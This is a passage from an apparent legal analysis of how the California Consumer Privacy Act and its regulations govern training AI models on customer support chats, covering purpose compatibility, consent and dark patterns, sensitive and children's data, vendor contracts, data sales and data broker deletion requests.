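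The Act's treatment of sensitive information supports the argument for allowing service improvement. Even after a person has limited the use of sensitive information, such as details of her health, a business may still use it to improve its service. Section 7027 of the regulations gives the example of a car rental firm that uses a customer's driving licence to test whether its text-recognition software reads licences correctly. If the Act permits this for sensitive data after the customer has limited its use, it is hard to call service improvement inherently unexpected. Internal research is not among the uses allowed after such a request, which suggests that the Act's drafters trusted it less.

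Regulators and privacy advocates answer that nothing on the list is automatically compatible. The list opens with the condition that a use must be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the original purpose or a compatible one. On their reading, the list still sets out what a business may hire a service provider to do with personal information. The cloud storage example also supports their view. The company used the data for research and development, which the example describes in words close to the listed purpose, but the agency still called the link weak.

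They can also point to the Act's definition of "research". Research must aim to contribute to public or scientific knowledge, and research on information that a business collected for other purposes must meet eight conditions. For example, the business must afterwards deidentify the information and use it "solely for research purposes". If "research" has this meaning in "internal research", the support company can't rely on that item to build a commercial product, because that is not a research purpose.

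Definitions in a statute normally apply wherever the defined word appears, but businesses have a fair argument that this definition describes academic work and makes little sense for internal research, which companies seldom publish. A careful lawyer could argue either side. Relying on the business reading would still be unwise, because service improvement is available and carries no such conditions.

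The regulators are right on the main question because the condition at the start of the list of purposes is in the statute itself, not just in the agency's rules. But having a listed purpose still helps a business in a close case, and service improvement helps more than internal research.

### What officials have said about AI

On 13 January 2025, Attorney General Rob Bonta issued two legal advisories on AI, one general and one for healthcare, according to a law firm's summary, Hunton's *California AG Issues Legal Advisories on the Application of California Law*. The general advisory lists the CCPA among the laws that already apply to companies developing or using AI. It restates section 1798.100(c), including the requirement that even a disclosed purpose be compatible with the context of collection. It also says that the Act places conditions on research, which suggests the Attorney General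 would not accept "internal research" as a label that covers every model a company builds. But an advisory does not change the law, and this one gives no separate test for training.

When CalPrivacy rewrote much of its regulations in 2025, it added nothing about AI or training to § 7002. It did add a requirement there that people be able to withdraw consent at any time, a rule it had declined to write in 2023. An earlier draft of the regulations defined artificial intelligence, but the agency removed the definition because the final text no longer used the term. The agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* says the regulations may apply to personal information processed by AI "whether stated expressly or not".

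The agency therefore considers that its general rule on purposes covers AI, but has chosen not to explain how. It took the same approach earlier, when a commenter asked it to bar connected-car companies from using location data for purposes unrelated to safety. The agency replied that this would depend on the facts. The Attorney General's 2025 settlement with the health website Healthline applied the purpose rule, but to data used for advertising.

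### How much data the purpose needs

Even when a purpose is compatible, § 7002 limits the personal information a business may use for it. The business must consider the minimum information the purpose requires, the possible harm to consumers, and any safeguards that specifically address that harm.

The minimum data necessary depends largely on how the company describes its purpose. If the purpose is to build the best possible assistant, every transcript might help a little, so none is unnecessary. If the purpose is to draft replies to common questions about deliveries and refunds, a much smaller set is enough. Regulators would probably insist on the narrower description, since Proposition 24's stated aims include limiting businesses to "specific, explicit, and legitimate disclosed purposes".

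The company can find the minimum number of transcripts it needs by experiment. It could fine-tune on 10,000 transcripts, have staff rate the drafts, and repeat with 50,000 and then 250,000. If the ratings stop rising at 50,000, it has evidence that 0.4% of its transcripts is enough. It should begin with the smallest set, because every larger test is itself a use of personal information. If it trains on all 12 million without testing smaller sets, it will struggle to show that it needed them all.

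The main harm from training on support chats is that the model could repeat a customer's details to a stranger. The regulations mention two safeguards, encryption and automatic deletion. Encryption protects the stored files but doesn't affect what the model writes, and automatic deletion would limit how long the extra copies exist. Masking, leaving out chats about health, removing duplicate texts (which models memorise more easily) and testing the finished model for leaked details all address the harm more directly.

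The same test applies to keeping data. If the company keeps ten-year-old chats only because some future model might need them, it has to justify that separately, whatever it decides about the current assistant. When a commenter raised concerns about old private messages on social networks, the California Privacy Protection Agency replied that a business may keep information only as far as is necessary and proportionate, even with consent.

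### Four uses of the transcripts

The company could use its transcripts to train models for several purposes besides the reply assistant. Customers' expectations at the time of the chat are the same for each purpose, so the results differ mainly because of how closely the purpose is linked to those expectations and how much data it uses.

| Use | Listed purpose it would rely on | Link to getting help | Probable result |
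|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing the support tool | Debugging | Strong | Passes |
| Fine-tuning the same tool | Service improvement | Open to argument | Could pass with a small, masked set |
| General model for sale | Internal research | Weak | Needs consent |
| Hiring screener | None that fits well | Very weak for customers | Needs customers' consent; agents' replies are arguable |

Suppose the support tool includes a small model that sends each chat to the right team, and it has begun sending messages about test strips to the team that handles lighting. Retraining the model on the misrouted chats would clearly be allowed. The retraining is a repair, which matches the regulations' strong-link example, and the list of business purposes includes "Debugging to identify and repair errors." The company would need the misrouted chats and some correctly routed ones for comparison, perhaps a few thousand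 in all. The risk is small because the model outputs only the name of a team.

The listed purpose doesn't cover the new assistant, though, because it applies to errors that impair "existing intended functionality", and the tool has never drafted replies. Slow answers may annoy customers, but they are not errors in an existing feature.

**Fine-tuning the same tool** is the company's actual plan and the closest case. The company would argue that the assistant works in the same chat window, for the same purpose, and gives people what they came for more quickly. A human agent still checks each draft. Service improvement is a listed purpose, and the Act permits it even for the sensitive information of people who have asked for limits. The factor on source and method also favours the company, since the regulations warn about use for a *different* product or service.

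A regulator would answer that the Fresno customer's request ended when her strips arrived. She gains nothing from the assistant unless she writes again, and her message about an illness may shape replies to strangers, who could even see her details if the model memorised them. The agency's example of a strong link concerns repair, while an assistant that writes is a new function. Research the agency cited in its 2023 reasons also found that people are particularly uneasy about uses they cannot see.

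The two sides also disagree about what "the service" is. The company sees it as the chat software it sells to many shops, and the listed purpose supports this view because it covers any service the business owns or controls. The customer sees it as one shop's help desk, and the compatibility test starts from what she expected. Training on one shop's chats to improve replies at another is less closely linked to the service she expected than using each shop's chats to improve only its own assistant. Fine-tuning a separate version for each shop would cost more but would remove much of this objection.

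The company controls most of what decides the outcome. It has the better argument if it trains on a modest set of ordinary chats, masks them, leaves out those about health and keeps the assistant inside the support tool. Training on all 12 million transcripts, including the Fresno customer's, would weaken its position, because it would probably fail the necessity test even if the purpose were compatible.

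**Training a general model for sale.** The company would use the transcripts to train a writing model to sell to businesses of any kind. Its best argument is that customers lose nothing, because the transcripts never leave its servers and buyers receive model weights that the company has tested for memorised text. It can also call the work technological development and point out that the weak-link example concerns an "unrelated" service, while a model trained on customer chats is at least related to writing to customers.

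The argument is unlikely to succeed. A writing model for law firms or estate agents is a different product, and a customer who wanted her parcel would not expect her data to be used to build it. Selling the model also undermines the claim that the research is internal, and mistakes would be harder to correct because buyers would have copies. The company's case is stronger if it sells only a customer support model, but that is still a new product for new customers and would be difficult to defend without consent.

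**Training a hiring screener.** Suppose the model scores job applicants by comparing their sample replies with those of agents whose chats went well. Customers did not expect this use, and no listed purpose helps much, so the company needs their consent or must leave their messages out. Leaving the messages out is difficult because a reply makes sense only alongside the question it answers. Staff could replace the real questions with invented ones.

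The case for using the agents' side of the chats is less clear. Employees expect their employer to review their work, and the company could argue that learning what good support looks like is part of ordinary management. The regulations also treat collecting employment-related information as a business purpose. But an agent who expects feedback on her own chats may not expect her employer to use them to screen job applicants. The regulations count hiring among "significant" decisions, and a screener trained on past agents could reject capable people who write differently from them. The business must weigh negative impacts on consumers, including Californian applicants. The company might defend a screener for its own hiring that uses only agents' replies, but selling it to other employers would be much harder to justify.

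### When the purpose fails

If a use fails the test, the company needs consent from each person whose information it wants to use. The Act defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed, and unambiguous" sign of agreement to a narrowly defined purpose, so continuing to use the chat after a policy change would not count. People can withdraw consent at any time, and after that the company can't rely on it for another training run. Most transcripts involve two people, so to use complete chats for the hiring screener, the company would need consent from both the customer and the agent.

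Businesses told CalPrivacy that requiring consent for innovation would be unworkable and would tire people out with requests. The agency replied that consent leaves room for innovation because it permits uses that would otherwise not be allowed. Asking for consent is reasonable for new chats, because the company can ask before the conversation starts. It is less useful for the 12 million old chats, because the people who wrote them may have changed their addresses or may never reply. For the reply assistant, the company could therefore rely on compatibility to fine-tune on a small, masked set of recent chats, and keep a written record of its reasons. It could then ask for consent only where it wants to use more chats.

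## Telling people and getting consent

The support company has to tell people that it fine-tunes on its chats, even where it needs nobody's consent to do so. The CCPA requires a business to give a notice at collection, at or before the moment it gathers information, and to keep a privacy policy on its website that describes all its data practices. Under § 7012 of the California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations, a business that does not give the notice at collection may not collect the information.

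### What the two documents must contain

| Subject | Notice at collection | Privacy policy |
|---|---|---|
| Categories of information | Those it will collect, including sensitive ones | Those it collected in the past 12 months |
| Sources | Not on the list | The kinds of source |
| Purposes | Why it collects and uses the information | The specific purpose of collection |
| Sale and sharing | Whether it sells or shares each category | What it sold or shared in the past 12 months, to whom and why |
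| Retention | How long it will keep each category, or how it will decide | Not on the list |
| Service providers | Not on the list | What it disclosed to them, and why |

Neither list mentions model training, so a business must choose how to describe it. Many would rather write "to improve our services", which covers fixing a bug as well as fine-tuning a language model. But the privacy policy must identify a *specific* purpose, in terms that give people a "meaningful understanding" of why the business collects their information. The phrase "improve our services" does not tell a customer that her messages will shape a program's replies to other people. It is safer to use the word "train" and say what the model does. Clear wording also helps the business with the purpose test, because prominent and explicit disclosures affect what people can reasonably expect.

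The company could put this beside the message box: "We use chats, including health details you mention, to train software that drafts replies for support agents. We keep chats for two years." It would also have to list the other categories it collects, say whether it sells or shares them, and link to its privacy policy. It may give the notice as a link, but the link must lead straight to the section with the required details, not to the top of a long policy.

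Retention periods are easy to get wrong in a training project because the stated period applies to a category of information wherever the business keeps it. A notice that lists a two-year retention period for chats is false if the engineers keep a cleaned export for five years.

The chat window usually belongs to a shop. When several businesses control the collection of personal data, each must give notice, but they can give a joint notice that covers all their practices. The shop's notice could therefore include the software company's name and its model training.

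Developers usually don't tell people when they scrape their data. A business that collects no information directly from people, and neither sells nor shares what it has, doesn't have to give them notice at collection. It still needs a privacy policy, but someone whose passport scan is in a web dataset has no reason to read the policy of a company they have never dealt with.

### When a business needs a new notice

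Section 7002(f) requires a new notice at collection when a business wants to collect a category of information it did not list or use information for a purpose incompatible with the one it disclosed. A compatible new purpose does not require a new notice under this rule, but the business must still disclose it. The support company could do so by adding the reply assistant to its privacy policy before the first training run, and it would be sensible to change the notice beside the chat window the same day.

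Under the last sentence of § 7002(f), any additional collecting or processing must also satisfy the rest of the section, including the consent requirement. To train a general writing model for sale, the company would therefore need to give a new notice and get each person's consent. Emailing all 400,000 Californian users about the new use would give them notice but would not get their consent.

### What counts as consent

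Section 7004 of the regulations governs how a business asks for consent. The request must be in plain language, and refusing must be as easy as agreeing. A pop-up that offers "Yes" and "Ask me later" fails because it gives no way to refuse. One that offers "Accept all" and "Preferences" fails because refusing takes more steps than agreeing. A "yes" button that is larger or brighter than the "no" button also fails. Silence, closing the window, and accepting general terms of use that mention the training among other things do not count as consent.

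The business must also ask for consent to the incompatible use separately. For example, the regulations say that an app that finds nearby petrol stations may not make people agree to let it sell their location to data brokers before they can see petrol prices. Similarly, a shop could not limit its help chat to customers who let the software company build a general model from their words.

Suppose the company writes "Help us make support better for everyone!" above a large green button marked "Sounds good" and a small grey link marked "Manage settings". The text never mentions training, the green button stands out, and refusing takes an extra screen. Under the regulations, this design is a dark pattern, meaning an interface that substantially impairs people's choice, so the company would never have had consent. Its good intentions would matter little, because the test depends mainly on the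 design's effect. A better version would read, "May we use this chat to train a writing program that we will sell to other companies?" and offer "Yes" and "No" in the same size and colour.

### Withdrawing consent after the model exists

Withdrawing consent must not involve unnecessary steps. The regulations do not explain what a business must then do with a model it has already trained.

If a person says no to training on her chats, the business must at least leave them out of the next run and should remove them from any export it kept only for training. A run in progress is harder to handle, because each further pass over her chats is new processing after she said no. Engineers could stop at a checkpoint, remove her chats and continue from there, although the weights would still reflect the earlier passes.

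AI companies that let users switch off training differ in which chats the choice covers. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, stops using a person's stored chats in future training runs but leaves them in models it has already trained and in runs already under way, according to *How do I change my model improvement privacy setting*. OpenAI promises only that "new conversations will not be used to train our models" in *How your data is used to improve model performance* (updated in March 2026), and gives no such assurance there about older ones. If either company relied on consent under the CCPA, the exception for runs under way would be hard to reconcile with a right to withdraw "at any time", and continuing to use old conversations would be even harder to defend.

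If a consumer withdraws consent after a model has been trained, a business would argue that the training was lawful when it happened and that withdrawal affects only later processing. This is the more natural reading, since the regulations describe consent as permission to collect or process, and the training is over. But the withdrawal rule has an exception that points to section 1798.145(r) of the Act, which protects a business that has already spent heavily, in reliance on consent, to produce a physical item such as a school yearbook. Neither the legislature nor CalPrivacy extended this exception to trained models, which are a similar sunk cost, so a regulator could infer that money spent on training is no excuse. The inference is weak on its own, and it matters only if using the model still counts as using the consumer's information.

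The support company can avoid much of this trouble because a fine-tuning run on a modest set of chats may take only hours or days. It can store each person's answer with the transcript, check for withdrawals just before each run, and record which transcripts each run used.

### Sensitive information and the right to limit its use

The regulations put the following in the category of sensitive personal information:

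- government identity numbers, and account or card details together with the codes that open the account
- precise location
- racial or ethnic origin, citizenship or immigration status, religious or philosophical beliefs, and union membership
- the contents of mail, email and text messages, unless the business is the intended recipient
- genetic data
- neural data
- biometric information that a business processes to identify someone
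- information a business collects and analyses about health, sex life or sexual orientation
- any personal information about someone the business knows is under 16

Neural data means information that comes from measuring the activity of the brain, spinal cord or other nerves. A headband that records brain waves collects it, and so does a wristband that picks up nerve signals to the hand. The definition excludes inferences from other kinds of data, such as a program's guess about a person's mood from their typing.

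A consumer can tell a business to limit its use of her sensitive information. The business then has 15 business days to stop every use outside a list of permitted purposes and to pass the instruction to its service providers. It may not require proof of identity, and it must wait 12 months before asking her to change her mind. If she decides to lift the limit, she must confirm that choice in a second step.

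The right to limit the use of sensitive personal information restricts less training than its name suggests. Two of the permitted purposes, service improvement and any processing that is not for the purpose of "inferring characteristics about a consumer", could cover the support company's assistant. Fine-tuning a model to write polite replies about deliveries is not meant to identify customers who have diabetes. The company could therefore still lawfully train on the Fresno woman's chat after she asked it to limit its use of her health details, provided the training passed the purpose test.

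Labelling chats is riskier because the reviewer's "diabetes supplies" tag comes from analysing information about the customer's health. If the company uses the tag to profile her, her right to limit the use of sensitive personal information applies. The company could instead tag chats by the kind of problem, such as "late delivery", and leave out the product.

The law is less certain for a model built solely to make predictions. Suppose a retailer trains a model on shopping records to predict which customers are pregnant. The retailer could argue that training only finds patterns across many people, and that it makes inferences about a particular consumer later, when it runs the model. A regulator would answer that the retailer trains the model in order to make those inferences. The regulator has the better case because the rule depends on the purpose of the processing.

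A business that uses sensitive information only for the permitted purposes does not have to offer the right to limit, but its privacy policy must say so. If the business collects sensitive information while it has no notice of the right posted, it needs consent to use that information for any other purpose. Information that the right to limit does not cover still has the Act's ordinary protections, including the purpose test.

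### Children and teenagers

A business must get permission under the Act before it sells or shares the information of someone it knows is under 16. A parent must agree for a child under 13, and children aged 13 to 15 can agree for themselves. No equivalent rule covers a business that trains its own model on a 14-year-old's chats. All personal information about a child the business knows is under 16 counts as sensitive, so the child can ask the business to limit its use, but that request has the gaps described above. A business that wilfully ignores a child's age counts as knowing it, so the support company could not ignore a customer's mention that she is in eighth grade.

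The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2877* (2024), by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have amended the CCPA to stop developers from using personal information about under-16s to train or fine-tune an AI system unless the child or a parent had authorised it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2877 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 25 June, notes that even with permission, developers would have had to deidentify and aggregate the data. Two days after the hearing, an amendment added an exception for developers who met certain conditions.

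The requirement to aggregate was a serious flaw in the design. Because aggregate information excludes individual records, a developer could have trained on statistics but not on the child's conversations, even with a parent's permission. For a language model, that is close to a complete ban. A rule that required permission and careful masking would have been easier to apply.

The Assembly passed AB 2877 on 20 May 2024 (Plural Policy, *AB 2877*), but the bill failed in the Senate, where a committee held it without a vote on 15 August (CalMatters, *AB 2877*).

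### What the largest developers tell their users

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford tested how well privacy documents explain training. They studied Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates have nearly 90% of the American chatbot market. They collected 28 documents by starting with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, following its links, and opening an account with each chatbot to see what a new user would see.

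They built their coding scheme from the CCPA's principles, some elements of European law, and extra categories for matters neither law describes, such as the collection of training data. Team members coded the documents by hand, and a colleague checked each person's work. Their main results were:

| Developer | Trains on chats by default | Clear way to opt out | Keeps chats indefinitely | Accounts for ages 13–18 |
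|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Not specified | Not specified | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Not specified | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The researchers conclude that all six appear to train on chats by default. For Amazon, they relied on a notice in its chatbot that the company might use interactions to improve its services, "including AI models". Amazon's written policies did not mention training. Anthropic's entry reflects a change it announced during the study. It had trained on chats only if users agreed, but moved to an opt-out system on 25 September 2025 (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*).

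Some of the other findings are less firm. The study reports that four of the six companies appear to train on children's chats, but Google did so only for teenagers who had opted in, and the researchers inferred the practice at Amazon, Meta and OpenAI from the lack of any statement about it. They also write that Amazon accepts users from 13, but list it in their table as refusing them. They list Google as having a clear opt-out, but write in the text that they found none. If a policy is so hard to read that careful researchers reach two answers, the disclosure is poor, but these details should not carry much weight.

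More importantly for the CCPA, nearly every company put facts about training in a help page or product notice and left them out of its main privacy policy. Piecing together OpenAI's practices took six documents. The regulations describe the privacy policy as a "comprehensive description" of a business's practices, so leaving out a fact the policy must contain, such as a specific purpose, is probably a breach. King and colleagues say only that the omissions raise questions about compliance. A separate help page is no defence, although a well-written one beside the chat box is more useful to most people than a complete policy they never open.

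Only Microsoft said it removed names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training. Business customers generally got better terms than individuals, since the companies typically didn't train on a business's data unless it opted in.

*Hey, You Should Probably Check Your Chatbot's Privacy Settings* (Kantrowitz, 2026) found that in March 2026 all six still trained on users' conversations unless people switched the setting off. OpenAI's current page says that it does this and that it still excludes business customers.

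Under the CCPA, a setting that is on by default is not consent, because silence never counts as consent. These companies must therefore be treating training as a purpose that people expect or that is compatible with running a chatbot. For ordinary questions typed into a chatbot in 2026, they have a reasonable argument if the notice is prominent. The argument is weaker for medical details that people confide and for data from a company's other products. The Act gives people no general right to opt out of a company's training on its own users' data, so the switches are largely voluntary. OpenAI's switch was labelled "Improve the model for everyone", which the researchers criticise as an appeal to guilt. If the company needed consent, § 7004 would apply to the wording, though none of the section's examples concerns guilt.

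Some critics doubt that better notices would help much. In *Comments of Consumer Reports* (Schwartz and Brookman, 2026), the consumer group urged the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) to prioritize limits on what companies may do by default over longer or clearer privacy policies. The group was responding to the agency's *Invitation for Preliminary Comments* (2026), which asked what people want to know but cannot find in privacy policies. The board's November 2026 agenda included staff recommendations on notices, and the agency's *Meeting Materials November 5-6, 2026* (2026) include presentations by King and Schwartz.

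### Whether a person can find out that a model used her data

A privacy policy describes what a company does in general, while the right to know lets a person ask about her own information. The business must confirm the request within 10 business days and answer within 45 calendar days, a deadline it can extend to 90 days. The answer covers the specific pieces of information it collected about her, their sources, the kinds of company that received the information, and the purposes for "collecting, selling, or sharing" it.

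That list omits the purposes for which a business *used* the information. If the support company collected a chat in 2023 to answer a question and fine-tuned a model on it in 2026, it could send the Fresno woman a copy and truthfully say that it collected the chat for customer support. She would not learn about the training. She could reasonably argue that the training export is another record of her information and that the company must disclose why it created the export, but the text does not clearly support this argument.

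Jaiyesimi and Wang report in *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA* that researchers at UCLA and USC used the right to know to ask OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and others for any personal information in their training data. The replies gave little information, and none addressed the question about training data. The researchers then joined a legal clinic at New York University in asking CalPrivacy to confirm that the right covers generative AI training and to set clearer rules for checking identity and for what a full reply must contain. The regulations now in force contain no such confirmation.

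These requests are difficult for companies to answer in practice. A developer holding billions of web pages may find a thousand people with the same name, and it must not reveal specific details to someone whose identity it cannot verify. Much of the material will also be publicly available information, which the Act does not cover. These reasons could justify refusing a request, but the company has to explain the refusal and cannot simply ignore the request. The request can also concern the training files, which a company can search, so it is not enough to answer that "models do not store text like a database", as Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training* puts it.

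A separate state law, Assembly Bill 2013, requires AI developers to disclose some information without being asked. Since 1 January 2026, developers of generative AI systems available to the public in California have had to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). The summary must include where the data came from, when the developer collected it and whether it includes personal information, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026). From the summary, the Fresno woman could learn that a dataset contains personal information, but not whether any of it is hers. King and colleagues expected little from the law for that reason and because they thought it would be hard to enforce. The law may not cover the support company's assistant, since only the shops' agents would use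 the assistant.

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued in late 2025 to block the law, mainly on free speech and trade secret grounds. On 4 March 2026 the federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend it, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). He found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and the law firm Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) emphasizes that he did not declare the law constitutional.

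xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Attorney General told that court that the law regulates only commercial speech, which the Constitution protects less strongly, as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reported in July. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief that the free-speech organisation filed on 22 July in favour of greater transparency. Developers must comply while the case continues.

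## Getting training data from other companies and passing it on

The support company receives its chats from shops and wants to send some of them to a firm that labels conversations and to an AI vendor that supplies the model for fine-tuning. It might also buy chats from another company to fill gaps. What each company may do with the same transcripts depends on its status under the CCPA, which depends mostly on the contract.

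Each recipient is either a service provider, which works under a restrictive contract, or a third party. Contractors follow nearly the same rules as service providers. Giving transcripts to a service provider is not a sale, so customers cannot opt out of it, but the provider may make little use of them for its own benefit. A third party may use them for its own purposes if the contract names those purposes, but customers can opt out if the transfer is a sale.

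### What a service provider may do for itself

Section 7050 of the California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations lists the purposes for which a service provider may keep, use or disclose a client's data. They include the purposes in the contract, hiring a subcontractor under the same rules, security, and legal duties. The provision that matters for training also lets the provider use the data internally to "build or improve the quality of the services" that the client receives from it. The contract doesn't have to mention this use, so a client doesn't prohibit training by leaving it out of the contract.

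Under this permission, the provider must supply the improved service to that client, so it cannot use the data to build a product the client doesn't buy. The use must also be reasonably necessary and proportionate. Older copies of the rule that still circulate omit this condition. The provider may not use the personal information to perform services for anyone else.

Two examples illustrate the last limit. An email marketing firm may study how one client's customers react to its messages and offer the improved service to everyone, but it may not use that client's mailing list to send another client's advertisements. A delivery firm may use the addresses it receives to spot faulty ones, but it may not compile them to advertise for another business or to sell to data brokers. Both firms may keep the general lessons they learn from the data, but they may not reuse the list itself for these other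 purposes. A trained model is hard to classify under this distinction because its weights hold mostly general lessons but occasionally also personal details, such as a customer's phone number.

### A vendor that wants one model for all its clients

Suppose the AI vendor serves 300 companies. Its contract with the support company covers fine-tuning a private version of its model, which is clearly allowed. The vendor also wants to add the transcripts to the training data for the shared model that all 300 companies use.

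It has a decent argument. The support company also uses the shared model, so improving the model improves the service that company pays for. In the email example, a provider may also offer an improved service to everyone.

The objection is that when the shared model drafts a reply for a bank, the vendor is using something it built from the Fresno woman's words to serve the bank. If the model learned from her chat only how to apologise for a late parcel, this resembles the marketing firm's general lessons, but if it can give her phone number to one of the bank's customers, it is much closer to reusing the mailing list.

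Pooling is also a problem because a service provider's contract must forbid it to combine the client's personal information with personal information from other sources, unless the Act or the regulations expressly permit this. A training set drawn from 300 clients looks like a combination. The vendor's permission to improve its services does not mention combining data, though the vendor would argue that the permission is express enough.

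The vendor's position is therefore reasonable if it masks the transcripts, removes duplicates and tests the model for memorised details, but weak if it trains on the raw transcripts, though none of the regulations' examples involves a trained model. The support company can avoid the dispute by adding a contract clause that forbids the vendor from training any shared model on its data. Section 7050 requires service providers to comply with their contracts, so a vendor that ignored the clause would violate the CCPA as well as the agreement. King and colleagues found that the largest developers typically give business customers this protection by default, but smaller vendors may not.

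The support company is itself the service provider for the shops' chats, so it has the same problem with the shops. If it trains one assistant on every shop's chats, each shop can raise the objections that the support company would raise against the vendor. If a shop's contract forbids training, the company must leave out that shop's chats, even if the customers would have expected the use. Fine-tuning a separate version for each shop, which also helped with the purpose test, would remove most of the difficulty.

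### What the contracts must contain

Sections 7051 and 7053 set the terms for service providers and for third parties that buy data.

| Term | Service provider | Third party |
|---|---|---|
| Specific purposes | Required | Required |
| No use beyond those purposes | Required, except for uses the rules permit | Required |
| No selling or sharing of the data | Required | Not on the list |
| No use outside the direct relationship with the client, including combining data | Required | Not on the list |
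| The same privacy protection the Act demands of the business | Required | Required |
| The business's right to check how the recipient uses the data | Required | Required |
| The business's right to stop and remedy misuse | Required | Required |
| Warning if the recipient can no longer comply | Required | Required |
| Arrangements for handling consumers' requests | Required | Not a separate term |

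Companies are most likely to get the purposes term wrong, because standard contracts often describe the purposes as "providing the services under this agreement". The regulations don't allow a description that merely refers to the whole contract. In its contract with the labelling firm, the support company could give the purpose as "to label support chats by topic and by quality of reply, so that the client can fine-tune its reply assistant". The labelling firm is a subcontractor because it receives the shops' chats through the support company, so its contract needs the full set of service provider terms.

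A recipient without a compliant contract is not a service provider, whatever the parties call it. Sending it customer transcripts may therefore be a sale, in which case the business should have offered customers an opt-out first. A third party without a compliant contract also may not collect, use or keep the data, so a vendor with only an oral agreement had no right to hold the transcripts or train a model on them.

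The Act gives a business a defence if it had no reason to believe the recipient would misuse the data. But under the regulations, a business that signs a contract and then never enforces it or uses its right to audit "might not be able to rely on" that defence. Steps suggested in the regulations include manual reviews, automated scans, and audits or tests at least once every 12 months.

The company could ask the vendor for a list of every training run that used the company's transcripts and for proof that the vendor deleted the export afterwards. It could also add a few invented customers to the transcripts and later prompt the vendor's shared model for their details. If the model supplied them, the company would have strong evidence of misuse, but a failure to supply them would prove little, because models seldom memorise text that appears only once in their training data.

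### When passing data on is a sale

The Act defines a sale as making personal information available to a third party "for monetary or other valuable consideration". A licence counts, even if the buyer must return the files after a year. No money needs to change hands:

- Two support-software companies swap transcripts so that both can train on a larger set. Each has sold personal information to the other.
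- The AI vendor takes 20% off its bill in return for the right to train any product it likes on the transcripts. This goes beyond what a service provider may do, and the discount is valuable, so it is a sale.
- The company gives a copy to a university laboratory and receives nothing. This is probably not a sale, although it is still a disclosure that must pass the purpose test. If the laboratory promises the company early access to its results, the answer could change.

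A company that offers an opt-out must still meet the purpose test. A customer who wanted her test strips would not expect the shop's software supplier to license her chat to a model developer, so the company would probably need her consent before the sale.

Selling sensitive information is still lawful within these limits. California's governor vetoed a bill that would have restricted the sale of location, biometric and other sensitive data, saying its "categorical ban" went too far, according to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*.

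### What the opt-out stops

A business that sells personal information must post a link that lets people opt out of the sale, usually labelled "Do Not Sell or Share My Personal Information". It may ask for a name to find the right records, but it may not demand proof of identity. It must also obey an opt-out preference signal, which a browser or other tool sends automatically on a person's behalf. On 4 December, CalPrivacy (2026) opened a formal comment period on new rules for these signals.

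After a person opts out of the sale of their information, the business has at most 15 business days to stop selling it. It must also notify anyone who bought the information between the request and the day it complied. It does not have to notify a developer that bought the transcripts before the request, and that developer may keep training on them within the terms of its contract.

The opt-out also does not restrict the business's own training. If the Fresno woman opts out, the support company can no longer license her chat to a developer, but it can still send the chat to the labelling firm and, if the purpose test allows, fine-tune its own assistant on it. The AI vendor can also still use the chat to improve its service within the limits of § 7050. The rule therefore favours companies with many users of their own. A developer that runs a popular chatbot can train on its users' conversations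 without offering an opt-out under the Act, while a smaller rival that has to buy conversations can use only those of people who have not opted out.

### Data brokers

A data broker is a business covered by the CCPA that knowingly collects the personal information of consumers with whom it has no direct relationship and sells it to third parties. A California law passed in 2019 requires data brokers to register, and the Delete Act of 2023 added a way to make all of them delete a person's data with a single request.

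Under the regulations in CalPrivacy's *Data Broker Registration and Accessible Deletion Mechanism*, a business has a "direct relationship" with a consumer only if she intentionally interacted with it to use, buy or ask about its products. Collecting data directly from her is not enough. A company with customers is still a broker for any information it sells that it collected outside its dealings with them. The registry therefore includes familiar names such as General Motors and T-Mobile, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Reveals Brokers Selling Data to AI Firms and Overseas* (2026).

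Under this definition, the support company would probably become a data broker if it licensed the transcripts to a model developer. Its software collects the Fresno woman's words directly, but she meant to talk to the shop and may never have heard of the company. As a data broker, the company would have to register every January, pay a $6,000 fee and process deletion requests from the state. Morrison Foerster's *Think You're Not a Data Broker?* points out that a data broker can't rely on an affiliate's registration.

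### How one request reaches every broker

Californians have been able to use the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) since 1 January 2026, and brokers have had to process their requests since 1 August. After the state checks that a person lives in California, they enter details such as their name, date of birth, postcode, email address and phone number. The platform hashes these details, turning each into a scrambled code that is always the same for the same input.

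Each broker must download the list of codes at least once every 45 days. It puts its own records into a standard format, so that "Björn O'Connor-López" becomes "bjornoconnorlopez". It then hashes them with the same method and looks for matches. When it finds one, it has 45 days from receiving the request to delete what it holds about the person, including inferences such as a guess about her income. It must tell its service providers and contractors to do the same. It must also keep enough information to recognise her later, so that it doesn't sell new data about her. If one email address matches several people, the broker stops selling their information instead of deleting it.

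A request can take up to 90 days to have full effect, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026), because it may arrive just after a broker has downloaded its list. The broker can keep selling the data in the meantime. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 883* (2026) cuts both 45-day periods to 30 days, which reduces the longest wait to about 60 days. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) lists the bill among the session's new laws. The bill sets no separate date for the shorter periods, so they should apply from 1 January 2027, when ordinary legislation from the 2026 session takes effect.

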